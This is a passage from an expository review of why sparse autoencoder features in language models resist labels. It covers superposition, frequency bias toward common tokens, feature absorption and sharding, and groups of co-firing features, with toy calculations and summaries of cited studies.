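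The capacity results assume that the directions are already known, but an SAE has to learn them from activations alone, so the results don't settle whether it fails. Shi and colleagues treat learning the directions as a separate problem, because different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations equally well. They describe a proof that one variant of the SAE recovers the true directions if the activations come from a particular kind of model. They also describe an analysis by Cui and colleagues in which ordinary SAEs recover the true directions only when the concepts are extremely sparse. Nobody knows whether the activations of real language models meet such conditions.

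Even full recovery wouldn't guarantee labels, because a feature could perfectly represent a pattern that people have no name for. Elhage and colleagues deliberately avoid defining a concept as something people understand. They argue that if a network for predicting protein structures learned an important chemical pattern, the pattern should count as a concept even if no chemist had a name for it.

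#### Too few features

An SAE with fewer features than the model has concepts must leave some concepts out or combine them. Suppose two concepts are equally frequent and never occur together, their directions have length 1 and overlap by c, and the SAE has only one feature for both. If the feature's direction matches concept 1, it also fires on concept 2 at strength c, and the average squared error is (1 − c²)/2. If it points halfway between the two, the error is (1 − c)/2. With c = 0.5, these errors are 0.375 and 0.25. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the halfway direction is better whenever the overlap is positive, and the resulting feature fires equally strongly on both concepts. If one concept is more frequent, the best direction is closer to that concept's direction.

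Nobody knows how many features a dictionary would need. Elhage and colleagues suggested that it might need a thousand or more times as many features as there are neurons. The main dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied had eight times as many.

#### Concepts that occur together

The sparsity penalty favours combining concepts that often occur together. If two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and are both present at strength 1, two separate features reconstruct the activation (1, 1) exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) also reconstructs it exactly, at strength 1.41, for a penalty of only 1.41λ. In an SAE that fixes the number of active features, using the combined feature leaves room for another. If the concepts sometimes occur apart, an SAE with enough features can learn the combined feature as well as the separate ones. Researchers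 have tested this with artificial data.

The language model itself may also combine concepts. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent three pairs of concepts in two dimensions. The two concepts in each pair were always present together, but their strengths varied independently. When the pairs were present less than about 5% of the time, the networks stored all six concepts separately. At 25% to 50%, each pair merged into a single direction that recorded roughly the sum of the two strengths. An SAE trained on a network with merged pairs could not separate the two concepts in a pair, because the network does not store the difference between their strengths. The SAE's combined feature would accurately describe what the network represents.

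#### Weak activations and simple encoders

The trade-off in the pentagon network also applies to an SAE's encoder. A low threshold lets a feature fire weakly on neighbouring concepts, and a high one makes it miss weak instances of its own concept. The encoder can reduce the problem by reading along a different direction from the decoder's. Garg and colleagues point out that a reading direction only has to avoid the directions in which the model stores other concepts, and doesn't have to match the direction in which it stores the concept being read. Shi and colleagues calculate the benefit for a purely linear reader and independent concepts that vary equally. If the concepts' directions are spread as evenly as possible, reading along the storage directions gives n/d times the error of the best alternative. Encoders tied to their decoders, like those Cunningham and colleagues used, lack this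 advantage.

Vompa argues that standard SAEs have a more basic limitation. Their encoders read each feature in a single linear step followed by a ReLU or a similar function, while a transformer can refine its reading over several steps. A language model might therefore store concepts too densely for an SAE to read. The argument relies on a result by Garg and colleagues that adding a ReLU and a bias to a linear reader hardly increases the number of concepts it can handle. But that result applies to readers that must work for every combination of concepts. In the on/off example from Shi and colleagues, which averages over inputs, the ReLU raised the explained variance from 50% to 99%. Vompa shows only that language models could store concepts this densely.

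### Testable predictions

If some features resist labels because the autoencoder failed to recover the model's underlying features, most of these unlabelled features should be mixtures of concepts that people can name separately. The top-activating examples of such a feature would fall into a few coherent groups, such as recipes, court rulings and weather reports, though no single label would fit them all. A feature whose examples form no groups would count against this explanation, unless it represents something that people have no name for.

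The unrelated examples should appear at different activation strengths depending on their cause. If interference causes them, they should appear mostly among the weaker activations, as they did for the Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied. Elhage and colleagues found a similar pattern in toy neurons that combined one heavily weighted concept with several lightly weighted ones. If the dictionary is too small and one feature covers two concepts about equally, both concepts should appear even among its strongest activations.

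If a feature combines concepts because the dictionary is too small, a larger dictionary should split it into features that are easier to label. A larger dictionary should help much less with concepts that nearly always occur together, because combining them lowers the sparsity penalty however many features are available. It can't help at all if the language model itself has merged the concepts.

Labels should also fail more often on tokens where many concepts are present, since that is mainly where a feature should fire on the wrong concept. If concept directions are random, k concepts of strength 1 typically produce interference of about √(k/d), where d is the number of dimensions. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.07 for 20 concepts and 0.14 for 80. Researchers can't count the concepts in a real model, but they could use the number of active SAE features as a rough substitute.

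The prediction about frequency is the biggest problem for the superposition explanation. In the toy model, when two concepts share a dimension, the more frequent one can be read with less interference, and an important concept gets its own dimension once it is frequent enough. As a concept becomes more frequent, other directions also move away from it. Features for "the" and "of" should therefore be among the easiest to label, and features that mix concepts should mostly involve rare ones. The frequency bias explanation suggests the opposite, that features for common words are the ones without labels. If so, the toy model's prediction is wrong.

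A common word may represent several concepts, each much rarer than the word itself. Elhage and colleagues suggest that early layers distinguish between uses of a token, such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Bricken and colleagues' hundred or more features for "the" in different contexts fit this idea. But if "the" makes up 6% of the text and a hundred features divide it equally, each fires on 0.06% of tokens. Arabic script made up 0.13% of Bricken and colleagues' training data, and its feature was easy to name. This roughly twofold difference in frequency seems too small to explain why one gets a label and the other doesn't.

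The other reply is that a feature can fire often without representing a frequent concept. It may respond to many rare concepts whose directions overlap with its own, so that their frequencies add up. A dense feature would then be a mixture, as the superposition explanation requires, and the frequent concepts would have clean features elsewhere in the dictionary. To test this, a researcher could check whether one common word, or a small group such as the articles, accounts for most of the activations of each unlabeled dense feature.

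## Why training favours frequent words

If the frequency bias explanation is right, a feature that helps a little on many tokens can lower an SAE's loss more than one that helps a lot on a few. Measurements on real SAEs partly confirm this advantage for common words. But a feature for a common word can still have a good label, so the bias alone does not explain why some features lack one.

### The value of one more feature

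Consider adding one feature to an SAE. It fires on a fraction p of all tokens. On those tokens it reduces the squared reconstruction error by g on average and adds c to the sparsity penalty, and on all other tokens it changes nothing. The average loss therefore falls by

p(g − c)

If g is smaller than c, the feature isn't worth having at any frequency. Otherwise, its value depends equally on how often it fires and how much it lowers the loss each time.

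Suppose, with invented numbers, that the SAE already has a general feature for "the" and room for one more feature. It could add one for "the" in mathematical text, which makes up 0.2% of tokens, or one for a rare technical term, which makes up 0.001%. The extra "the" feature would lower the loss only a little each time it fired, because the general feature already captures most of what "the" contributes. The rare term's feature would lower the loss much more per firing, because no existing feature captures that term.

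| New feature | p | Net saving per firing, g − c | Reduction in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" in mathematical text | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |
| Rare term | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.00001 |

Each time it fires, the feature for "the" reduces the loss by only a hundredth as much as the feature for the rare term. But it fires 200 times as often, so it lowers the average loss twice as much. The rare term's feature would lower the average loss more only if it reduced the loss by over 200 times as much per firing.

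A net saving of 0.01 is plausible only if the new feature adds almost nothing to the penalty. If it fired alongside the general "the" feature, the added penalty could easily exceed the saving. But the new feature can also replace the general one on mathematical text. In the four-feature example from the introduction, two features fired on "the" in "the integral converges", and the total loss was 0.28. A single feature pointing along the activation (2, 1) would rebuild it without error at strength 2.24, with a penalty of 0.22. This would remove 0.05 of squared error and slightly reduce the penalty, so c would be negative.

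An SAE that fixes the number of active features has no sparsity penalty, but each feature that fires takes the place of another. Here, c is the error that the displaced feature would have removed.

The SAE's loss also contains no measure of a concept's importance. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, high importance could offset a concept's rarity. An SAE's loss depends on the size of the reconstruction error, so a rare concept that contributes little to the activation vector has low priority even if the language model relies on it heavily.

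### When one word gets many features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, apply this reasoning to a whole dictionary. Concept i is present on a fraction pᵢ of tokens, and the SAE devotes nᵢ features to it. If Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains when the concept is present, the average loss is

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

and training has to divide N features among the concepts so as to make this sum small.

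In the simplest case, every concept is either absent or present at strength 1. When a concept is present, its loss is 1 without a feature and λ, from the penalty, with one. More features don't reduce the loss further. A concept's first feature therefore lowers the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), which is the formula above with g = 1 and c = λ. The best solution gives one feature to each of the N most common concepts. Michaud and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier evidence that SAEs learn features for concepts roughly in order of frequency. Under these assumptions, "the" gets only one feature, but gets it before "integral" does.

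An SAE can use more features for a word only if the word's activations vary. Michaud and colleagues study concepts that take a continuous range of values, which they call feature manifolds. They trained SAEs on points from a circle. The SAEs could divide the circle into shorter and shorter arcs, with one feature for each arc, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of features. The activations of "the" might vary with context in a similar way, although the experiments did not include function words.

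Suppose the loss from each concept falls as n^(−β), where a small β means that it falls slowly. One more feature for concept i then lowers the average loss by about βpᵢ/nᵢ^(1+β). In the best allocation this gain is the same for every concept, since otherwise moving a feature from one concept to another would help. It follows that

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β))

With β = 1, a word that is 100 times as common as another gets 10 times as many features. If each word's occurrences are split equally among its features, a feature for the common word fires 10 times as often as one for the rarer word. Without splitting, it would fire 100 times as often.

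In the worst case, nearly all the features go to common concepts. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so it becomes a shrinking share of the dictionary. In one simulation where only the most common concept could absorb extra features, an SAE with 100 million features had features for only 3 million concepts.

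It is unclear whether real SAEs behave like this. Zipf's law corresponds to α = 0, which avoids the worst case for any positive β. But concepts may not follow the same curve as words, and Michaud and colleagues don't know α or β for real models. They also found that the loss stopped improving early when the points on an artificial manifold varied in distance from the origin. They suggest that manifolds may not be a problem in practice if real activations vary in the same way.

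Their model also can't explain why some features resist labels. It assumes that each feature belongs to a single concept and that the directions of different concepts don't overlap, which rules out polysemantic features. A dictionary that fits these assumptions might have too many features for "the", but a person could label each one with the word and its context.

### Reconstruction error and token frequency

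In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) looked for the bias in a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. They gave the model one token at a time, preceded only by the start-of-text marker, and measured how well the SAE reconstructed the resulting activation. In layers 5, 8 and 11, the error was lower for tokens that are more common in web text. Common tokens also activated fewer features. The relationship between frequency and error was weaker for pairs of tokens, but in the same direction.

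The derivation predicts this pattern, but the evidence is only a correlation, and common tokens may be easier to reconstruct for other reasons. A stronger test would train two SAEs on texts that differed only in how often certain tokens appeared. The measurement also leaves out context, so it shows how well an SAE represents "the" on its own, not in a sentence.

Dooms and Wilhelm argue that isolated tokens still matter because a token's activation stays close to what the token would produce alone, even in deep layers. They compared the activation at the end of a prompt with those of isolated tokens. In Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the closest match was the prompt's own last token, or a near-identical one, more than 20% of the time. An SAE can therefore remove much of its error by learning the activations that common tokens produce, especially since some short sequences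 occur over a million times as often as others.

Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in these SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They consider such features uninteresting and propose storing token information in a separate table so the features can represent something else.

Uninteresting features can be easy to label. Dooms and Wilhelm described the first 21 features of the layer 8 SAE by hand. Nine of them responded to a single token each, including "told", "recipe" and "example", and only two of the nine tokens, "in" and "With", were function words. They were unsure what two of the 21 features meant, and they classified neither as responding to a single token or a set of tokens. The sample is too small to estimate rates, but the features for frequent tokens were among the easiest in it to name.

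The list also includes a feature that responds to "Anglo", "Alred" and "Pf", which have no obvious connection. Dooms and Wilhelm found that the most common tokens have dedicated features, while less common tokens share features, usually with tokens of similar meaning. In larger SAEs, each feature responds to fewer tokens. These results fit the toy model's prediction that features mixing several concepts should mostly involve rare concepts.

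Large dictionaries can also have several features for the same function word. In an SAE with 49,152 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia lists one feature labelled as instances of "the" in various contexts and another labelled as the definite article "the". The labels don't explain how the two features differ.

### How many features fire on common tokens

Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, counted how many features ever fire on the most common tokens. They ran 10,000 documents, about 5 million tokens, through Gemma 2 9B and decomposed the activations from three layers using SAEs with 1,048,576 features each. They then built a graph linking each feature to every token on which it fired at least once. Between 88% and 92% of the features fired at least once.

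The ten most common tokens were the full stop, the comma, the line break, the space and the words "the", "and", "to", "of", "a" and "in". The table gives the share of features that fired on at least one token in each group.

| Tokens | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 23% | 51% | 37% |
| Full stop, comma and "the" | 37% | 67% | 55% |
| All ten | 49% | 76% | 68% |

These shares are less striking than they look, because common tokens have more opportunities to activate a feature. In the corpus Zhang and colleagues took their documents from, the 15 most common tokens make up about 23% of the text. If the top ten make up a fifth of it, a feature that fired on ten tokens at random would have an 89% chance of firing on at least one of them. The count would therefore be high even if features fired regardless of how common a token was. A fairer comparison would measure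 how many different features fire on equal numbers of common and rare tokens.

The results also apply more to punctuation than to grammatical words. Zhang and colleagues define function tokens as the 122 most common tokens, which make up 40% of the text. In layer 20, the full stop alone activates half of the features. Adding "the" to the full stop and comma raises the share by only 4.5 percentage points, partly because many features that fire on "the" also fire on punctuation.

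Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation, the function token hypothesis, for why so many features fire on these tokens. A word such as "the" gives little information about what comes next, so the model has to gather information from the context at that point. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model and tracked its loss for different kinds of next token. The loss for a content token was 4.27 when it followed a function token and 3.08 when it followed another content token. The loss for function tokens was lower still. They argue that the need to predict what follows function tokens leads the model to learn more features and to reactivate the useful ones at those tokens.

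Zhang and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with three features from a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions. In a prompt that asked for the capital of Russia and requested the answer in Chinese, one feature fired on "Russia" and another on "Chinese". Both fired again on later function tokens, such as "the" and the line break. The researchers then asked where Mount Fuji is and artificially activated the "Chinese" feature on the final line break alone. The model answered "Japan" in Chinese instead of English. When they activated the "Russia" feature instead, it answered "Russia".

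If this happens generally, the activations of "the" vary a great deal with context, so an SAE can benefit from splitting "the" into many features. But many features that fire on function tokens would represent the context and have little to do with the words themselves. A feature that fires on "Russia" and on some later instances of "the" still represents a single concept, Russia, although a person who looks only at the highlighted tokens could easily think it is polysemantic.

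### Features for a single word

If frequent words received most of the features, function words should be prominent among features that respond to only one word. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* searched for such features among 3.9 million from SAEs on six models. The criteria are strict. A feature's strongest activation, v₁, has to be well above its second strongest, v₂:

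(v₁ − v₂)/v₁ ≥ 0.3

At least 12 of the feature's 20 top activating tokens also have to be forms of the same word, and the token has to be a complete word.

In GPT-2 small, 364 features met these criteria, 331 of them in layer 0. Sorting the layer 0 features by the frequency rank of their token gives the following shares.

| Frequency rank of the token | Single-token features | Other features |
|---|---|---|
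| Top 1,000 | 5.7% | 20.4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 66.5% | 26.7% |
| Below 10,000 | 27.8% | 52.9% |

Words of middling frequency are heavily over-represented among single-token features. The study suggests that these words are common enough to get their own features, while rare words share features and very common words can be represented by features that depend on context. Its statistical tests also reject the hypothesis that words receive single-token features in proportion to their frequency.

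This rules out a strong version of frequency bias, in which function words take most of the dictionary, but not the version derived above. The shares correspond to roughly 19 features for the 1,000 tokens in the top band, 220 for the 9,000 in the middle band and 92 for the roughly 40,000 in the bottom band. That is about 19, 24 and 2 features per thousand tokens. A token in the top band is therefore nearly as likely to have its own feature as one in the middle band, and both are about ten times as likely to have one as a token in the bottom band. The derivation predicts an advantage like this over rare words when each concept needs only one feature, but it doesn't explain why the top band falls slightly behind the middle one.

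The criteria may also miss many features for function words. A feature that fires on "the" at strengths of 10, 9.8 and 9.7 in its top examples fails the test for a gap between the top two activations, even though it responds to only one word. The study calls every feature that failed any of the tests polysemantic, so the 20.4% in the table could include features that respond only to "the" in particular contexts.

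#### The effect of deleting them

To measure what single-token features do, the study identified them a different way, by how closely a feature's decoder direction matches the model's own vector for a token. It then removed each feature's contribution wherever it fired and recorded the change in the token's logit, the score the model uses to calculate how likely that token is to come next.

| Type of word | Share of single-token features | Average change in logit | Features with a change above 0.1 |
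|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | 0.7% | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | 4.6% | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 8.4% | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | 52.0% | −0.063 | 13% |

Function words have few single-token features, but deleting one lowers the token's logit by 0.220 on average, more than three times the drop of 0.063 from deleting a feature for a content noun. If other logits stay the same, these changes lower the odds of the token by about 20% and 6%, respectively. The averages cover only positions where the feature is active, so the difference doesn't arise simply because function-word features fire more often.

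These effects depend on which SAE supplies the features. The study matched 474 pairs of features for the same tokens in two kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, and compared how many later layers were disrupted when each feature was deleted. The counts differed by at most two layers for 93% of the pairs involving code or mathematics, but for only 29% of those involving function words. The study's explanation is that several features share the representation of a frequent word, and different SAEs split it among their features differently. But the function-word group covers only 21 distinct tokens, and one of them is "al" from "et al.", which is not usually considered a function word.

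### Three meanings of "dominate"

The claim that function words dominate an SAE can mean three things, each of which requires separate evidence: that function words have many features of their own, that their features are the strongest, or that many features respond to them as well as to other things.

Function words have many features only relative to how few function words there are. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred features for "the", which is a lot for one word but would be less than 1% of a dictionary with 16,384 features. The 4.6% share of single-token features is also large for such a small class of words, but small compared with their share of the text. Dooms and Wilhelm's estimate of 35% to 45% is much higher, but it includes all common tokens, and most of the single tokens in their list of examples are not function words.

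How often features fire is indirect evidence of whether SAEs split common concepts until all features are about equally frequent. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 features on models that search for documents, and found that a few features were very common and most were rare, in a pattern close to Zipf's law. In these models, at least, splitting didn't even out the frequencies. The features were a mixture of words and broader topics, so the common ones were not necessarily function words.

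The claim about strength is harder to assess, because none of these studies ranks features by activation and then checks how many respond to function words. The deletion experiment measures the effect on the model's output, which can be large even when a feature's activation is modest. As for firing frequency, if "the" makes up 6% of a text, a feature that responds only to "the" can fire on at most 6% of tokens, below the usual 10% threshold for a dense feature. A dense feature must therefore respond to several common words or to something else.

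The claim about mixing matters most for explaining why some features lack labels. A person can label a feature that fires only on "the", or only on "the" in mathematical text. But if a feature fires on "the", on mathematical terms and on unrelated text, neither a word nor a topic describes it. Zhang and colleagues' graph is compatible with many such features, but it can't identify them because it records only whether a feature ever fired on a token. To find them, a researcher has to check whether a feature fires on a function word because of the context, as in the Russia example, or responds separately to the word and to an unrelated topic.

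## How one feature comes to mix grammar and meaning

Most tokens have both a grammatical role and a meaning, so a feature can respond to both without being faulty. Zhang and Wang give the example of "Socrates" in "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal." The first "Socrates" is a particular word, a person's name, the subject of a premise, a stand-in for any individual in an argument of this form, and a capitalized word at the start of a sentence.

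An SAE can give a word's grammar and meaning separate features. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, used the public feature browser for a one-layer model to look up the token "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. Only four features contributed noticeably. One responds to forms of "grow", one to verbs ending in "-ing", one to words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and one to verbs connected with the body. Grindrod chose this example because it is unusually clean. On most tokens, more features fire, and some are hard to relate to the word.

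In other cases a single feature seems to respond to both grammar and meaning. Four patterns can give a labeller this impression. The table shows where a feature would fire under each pattern, using "the" and mathematical text as an invented example.

| Pattern | "The" in mathematics | "The" elsewhere | Other words in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction of "the" and mathematics | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
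| Feature for "the" with an absorbed exception | Does not fire; a more specific feature fires | Fires | Does not fire |
| One of two shards of "the" | Fires | Does not fire; a feature with nearly the same direction fires | Does not fire |
| Mixture of "the" and mathematics | Fires | Fires | Fires |

A conjunction and a shard can fire on exactly the same tokens. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare their decoder directions or their effects on the model with those of other features.

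### A common word in one kind of text

The best-documented conjunctions are features for one token in one kind of context. Bricken and colleagues found many, including one for "<" in HTML and one for "the" in mathematical prose. The feature for "the", from their smallest dictionary (512 features), fires most strongly on "the" but also on words such as "special" and "this", so a label that mentions only "the" would be incomplete.

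These words are alike in what follows them. The feature makes the model more likely to predict words such as "denominator" and "latter", which continue a noun phrase in a mathematical text. In a one-layer model, researchers can read a feature's effect on the next token almost directly from its decoder direction. Here the effect shows a single pattern that is hard to see from the activating words alone.

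The dictionary with 16,384 features divides the pattern further. One feature for "the" in machine learning texts makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely to come next, one in abstract algebra does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup", and one in gravitation and field theory does so for "gauge" and "Lagrangian". Because their effects differ by topic, these features are more than copies of a general feature for "the".

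A researcher can distinguish a conjunction from a mixture by testing each half separately. If a and b are the strengths of two concepts, a conjunction should follow min(a, b), which is zero unless both are present, while a mixture should follow max(a, b), which is positive if either is present. Zhang and Wang use these formulas on artificial data, where they know a and b. In a real model, a researcher can roughly approximate this test by checking whether the feature fires on "the" in a recipe and on "integral" in a proof.

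A feature can represent a conjunction without superposition. Bricken and colleagues note that the layer they studied is well suited to combining information from several tokens, so the language model may compute the conjunction itself. The SAE may also create it. In an example Grindrod takes from Leask and colleagues, a small SAE has five features, for circles, squares, red, blue and green. A larger one can instead have six, one for each pairing of colour and shape, such as "blue square" or "red circle". A text about a blue square then activates one feature instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty even if the model stores colour and shape separately.

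The frequency of "the" helps to explain why so many features combine it with a topic, but not why any of those features would lack a label. An explainer that names only the word or only the topic has made an error that a better explainer could fix.

### A general feature with exceptions

In feature absorption, a feature that appears to track a general concept fails to fire on certain instances of it, and another feature fires instead. Kim and colleagues credit David Chanin and colleagues with identifying this problem, and they extend the idea to a category they call incoherent splitting. In their "sta" pair, feature 13143 fires on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 fires only on "state".

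Each feature looks fine on its own, and "references to 'state'" accurately labels the second. One expert noticed only after reading the two sets of examples side by side that the first feature seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state".

The sparsity penalty can produce this gap. Suppose the model represents the spelling "sta" by the direction (1, 0) and whatever is specific to "state" by (0, 1). If we ignore what is specific to other words, "static" has the activation (1, 0) and "state" has (1, 1). An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features to reconstruct "state".

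The autoencoder can do better by changing the second feature's decoder direction to (0.71, 0.71), so that this feature also supplies the spelling. The first feature must then stay inactive on "state". An encoder row of (1, −1) does this by giving 1 on "static" and 0 on "state". An encoder row of (0, 1.41) makes the second feature fire only on "state".

| Word | Strengths with separate features | Penalty | Strengths with absorption | Penalty |
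|---|---|---|---|---|
| "static" | 1 and 0 | λ | 1 and 0 | λ |
| "state" | 1 and 1 | 2λ | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both versions use two features and reconstruct both words exactly, but absorption saves 0.59λ every time "state" occurs.

After absorption, the "state" feature represents both a spelling and a meaning. Someone reading its examples sees only the word, because every instance of "state" has both properties. The same can happen with any general concept and a more specific one. Grindrod describes a feature for women's names that stops firing on "Lily" once "Lily" has its own feature.

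The mixing comes from the sparsity penalty combined with concepts that imply one another. Superposition is not the cause, because the two directions in the calculation are perpendicular. Frequency matters indirectly, since the total saving is 0.59λ times the share of tokens that are "state", so absorbing common exceptions saves the most. Researchers have designed nested dictionaries, known as Matryoshka SAEs, to counter this effect.

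Activating examples are poor evidence of absorption because they include only text on which a feature fires. To test for absorption, a researcher has to collect text that fits the feature's label and look for places where the feature doesn't fire. For "sta", this would mean running many sentences containing "state" through the SAE. The expert compared only a few examples from each feature, which is enough to suspect an exception but not to confirm that feature 13143 never fires on "state".

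### Two features for nearly the same direction

Zhang and Wang describe a different kind of division, feature sharding, in which two features have similar decoder directions but different encoder rows, so they add nearly the same thing to the activation in different contexts. For example, an SAE might have one feature for colour in gendered language and another for colour in a certain grammatical position, but no general feature for colour. Someone reading either feature's examples would see colour mixed with an irrelevant context.

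Their main case is a pair of features from an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. One fires on the definite article, and the other on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". The two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, but the encoder rows have a cosine similarity of only 0.21. In a sample of 192 texts, the article feature fired 316 times and the possessive feature 57 times, but they fired together on only seven tokens.

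To test whether the two features have similar effects, Zhang and Wang wrote 20 short prompts, such as "Her stated" and "The committee's primary", and kept the 18 in which neither feature was active at the last token. For each feature separately, they scaled its decoder direction to about 5% of the typical length of the model's activation, added it to the activation at that token, and measured the change in the logit of "aim" as the next token.

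| Direction added | Average change in logit | Prompts with an increase |
|---|---|---|
| Article feature | +0.556 | 15 of 18 |
| Possessive feature | +0.611 | 16 of 18 |

The changes also followed almost the same pattern across prompts (cosine 0.94). For comparison, Zhang and Wang added the directions of two other features that fired about equally often but pointed in other directions. On average, the original pair raised the logit by 0.47 more than these controls (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.60).

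The test supports a shared effect, but only on one next token, which the researchers chose after an exploratory search. A cosine of 0.74 is an angle of about 42 degrees, so the features could differ in their effects on other tokens. Articles and possessives both introduce noun phrases, so the shared part of their directions may represent that a noun is coming, while the rest may represent a real difference between "the" and "'s". In that case, the labels "definite article" and "possessive" would be accurate but would omit what the features have in common.

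Separate firing alone is weak evidence of sharding, because most pairs of unrelated features also fire on separate tokens. The two features fired at largely separate positions in 21.5% of pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, compared with 80% of matched pairs with a low cosine. Zhang and Wang therefore gave a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, examples from both kinds of pair without telling it which kind each pair was. The model judged whether the two features covered different subclasses of one category, then repeated the judgment with the order of the features reversed.

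The model gave this verdict consistently for 13.3% of the similar pairs in the matched comparison and 3.3% of the controls. It was unable to assess over half of the pairs in each group. One pair that passed has a feature for "they" and another for "he" and "she". Another pair divides forms of "be", with "It is set in common time" on one side and "He was promoted to flight lieutenant" on the other. Either pair could reflect a distinction that grammarians also make, such as singular and plural, so the boundary between shards need not be arbitrary.

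Sharding and absorption can look alike in these measurements. In the "state" calculation, the two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.71 and the features never fire together, so the pair would pass the same threshold. The difference is that in absorption, one feature's label also covers the other's cases. The label "words beginning with 'sta'" covers "state", so that feature has a gap where it fails to fire on the word. Neither feature has a gap in the sharding example, because "definite article" doesn't cover "whose".

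The SAE's loss explains why near-duplicate shards can persist. Merging two features that fire on the same tokens lowers the sparsity penalty, but merging two that fire on different tokens does not, because each token activates only one of them either way. This explanation doesn't require superposition, since it applies even to a single concept with its own direction. Frequency may explain why common words such as articles attract several features, but Zhang and Wang did not test this.

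### Unrelated triggers

A truly mixed feature fires on unrelated concepts. Zhang and Wang give the imaginary example of a feature that fires on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles. Confirmed examples from real SAEs are harder to find. Dooms and Wilhelm described a candidate in GPT-2 small, a feature for "Anglo", "Alred" and "Pf", but those tokens could still share an effect that a list of them doesn't show.

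For one of the features that fire on "growing", Grindrod reproduces an automatic label that lists first-person pronouns, actions and adverbs about the passage of time. The examples seem to have little in common, with "wanted" and "my" near the top of the range of activation strengths, "roughly" and "halfway" further down, and "without" and "intimidating" below that. But the person who labelled the feature by hand wrote that it responds to words predicting "me", "myself" or "I", and ended the label with a question mark. If that guess is right, the words that activate the feature share a pattern in which word is likely to come next.

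A feature has to pass three tests to count as a mixture. Each trigger should activate the feature on its own, which rules out a feature that responds only to the combination. The triggers should appear among strong activations as well as weak ones, since weak activations alone could be interference. The feature should also have no single effect that makes sense for all of its triggers. This last test is harder to apply in a deep model than in a one-layer model, because later layers also process what the feature adds.

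Superposition can naturally explain a mixed feature if the SAE has too few features or reads overlapping directions imperfectly. But a language model can also produce a mixture without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common concepts, A to D, never occur together, and each is followed by a different token. The loss for each prediction is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

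If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty. The rest of the time it has to guess among three tokens, so the average loss is

¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens, so the loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions. Bricken and colleagues found a similar result in practice when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This constraint eliminates superposition, but the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

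An SAE trained on the neuron in the example could not separate A from B, even with a larger dictionary, because both produce the same activation.

Frequency bias alone would mostly produce features that mix rare concepts. A feature that responded separately to "the" and to an unrelated topic would be stronger evidence that common words cause the missing labels, but none of the features examined here clearly does this.

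### Features that make sense in groups

A feature's examples sometimes don't show what it does, because its role depends on which other features fire with it. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom searched for groups of features that fire together in SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. For each pair of features, they divided the number of tokens on which both fired by the number on which at least one did. They removed the connections with the lowest ratios until no connected group had more than 200 features, and examined some of the small groups by hand.

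In the first layer of GPT-2 small, one group of eight features includes seven that each respond to one day of the week. The eighth, feature 8838, also looks like a feature for "Tuesday" because that word dominates its examples, but it fires alongside the other day features when the token has no space before it. For example, the tokenizer has separate tokens for "Friday" with and without a preceding space, and the one without activates both the Friday feature and feature 8838 about equally strongly.

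The label "Tuesday" would therefore miss a second role, related to the token's form rather than its meaning. A labeller who sampled weaker activations might find other days and conclude that the feature was noisy. Clarke and colleagues found similar groups in which one feature marks the difference between American and British spellings, or between "German" and "Germans".

Such a group represents seven days in two forms with eight features, rather than one for each of the 14 combinations. But it activates two features on some tokens, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

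Other groups of features combine a function word with differences in meaning. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one feature fires on every "of" in expressions of quantity, while others distinguish "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some of" feature fires more strongly than the "all of" feature on "many of", but less strongly on "almost all of". A label that describes only when a feature fires leaves out these differences in strength.

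Another group of features in the same layer responds to the possessive "'s" or apostrophe. One responds most strongly after named people, as in "Fisher's", another after people in a general role, as in "plaintiffs'", and a third after inanimate things, as in "valve's". Each combines a grammatical marker with a category of meaning, and each has a sensible label. In cases between the categories, one feature weakens as another strengthens. Clarke and colleagues suggest that several features fire together when the model's reading is uncertain, though they might also do so because an intermediate case has both properties.

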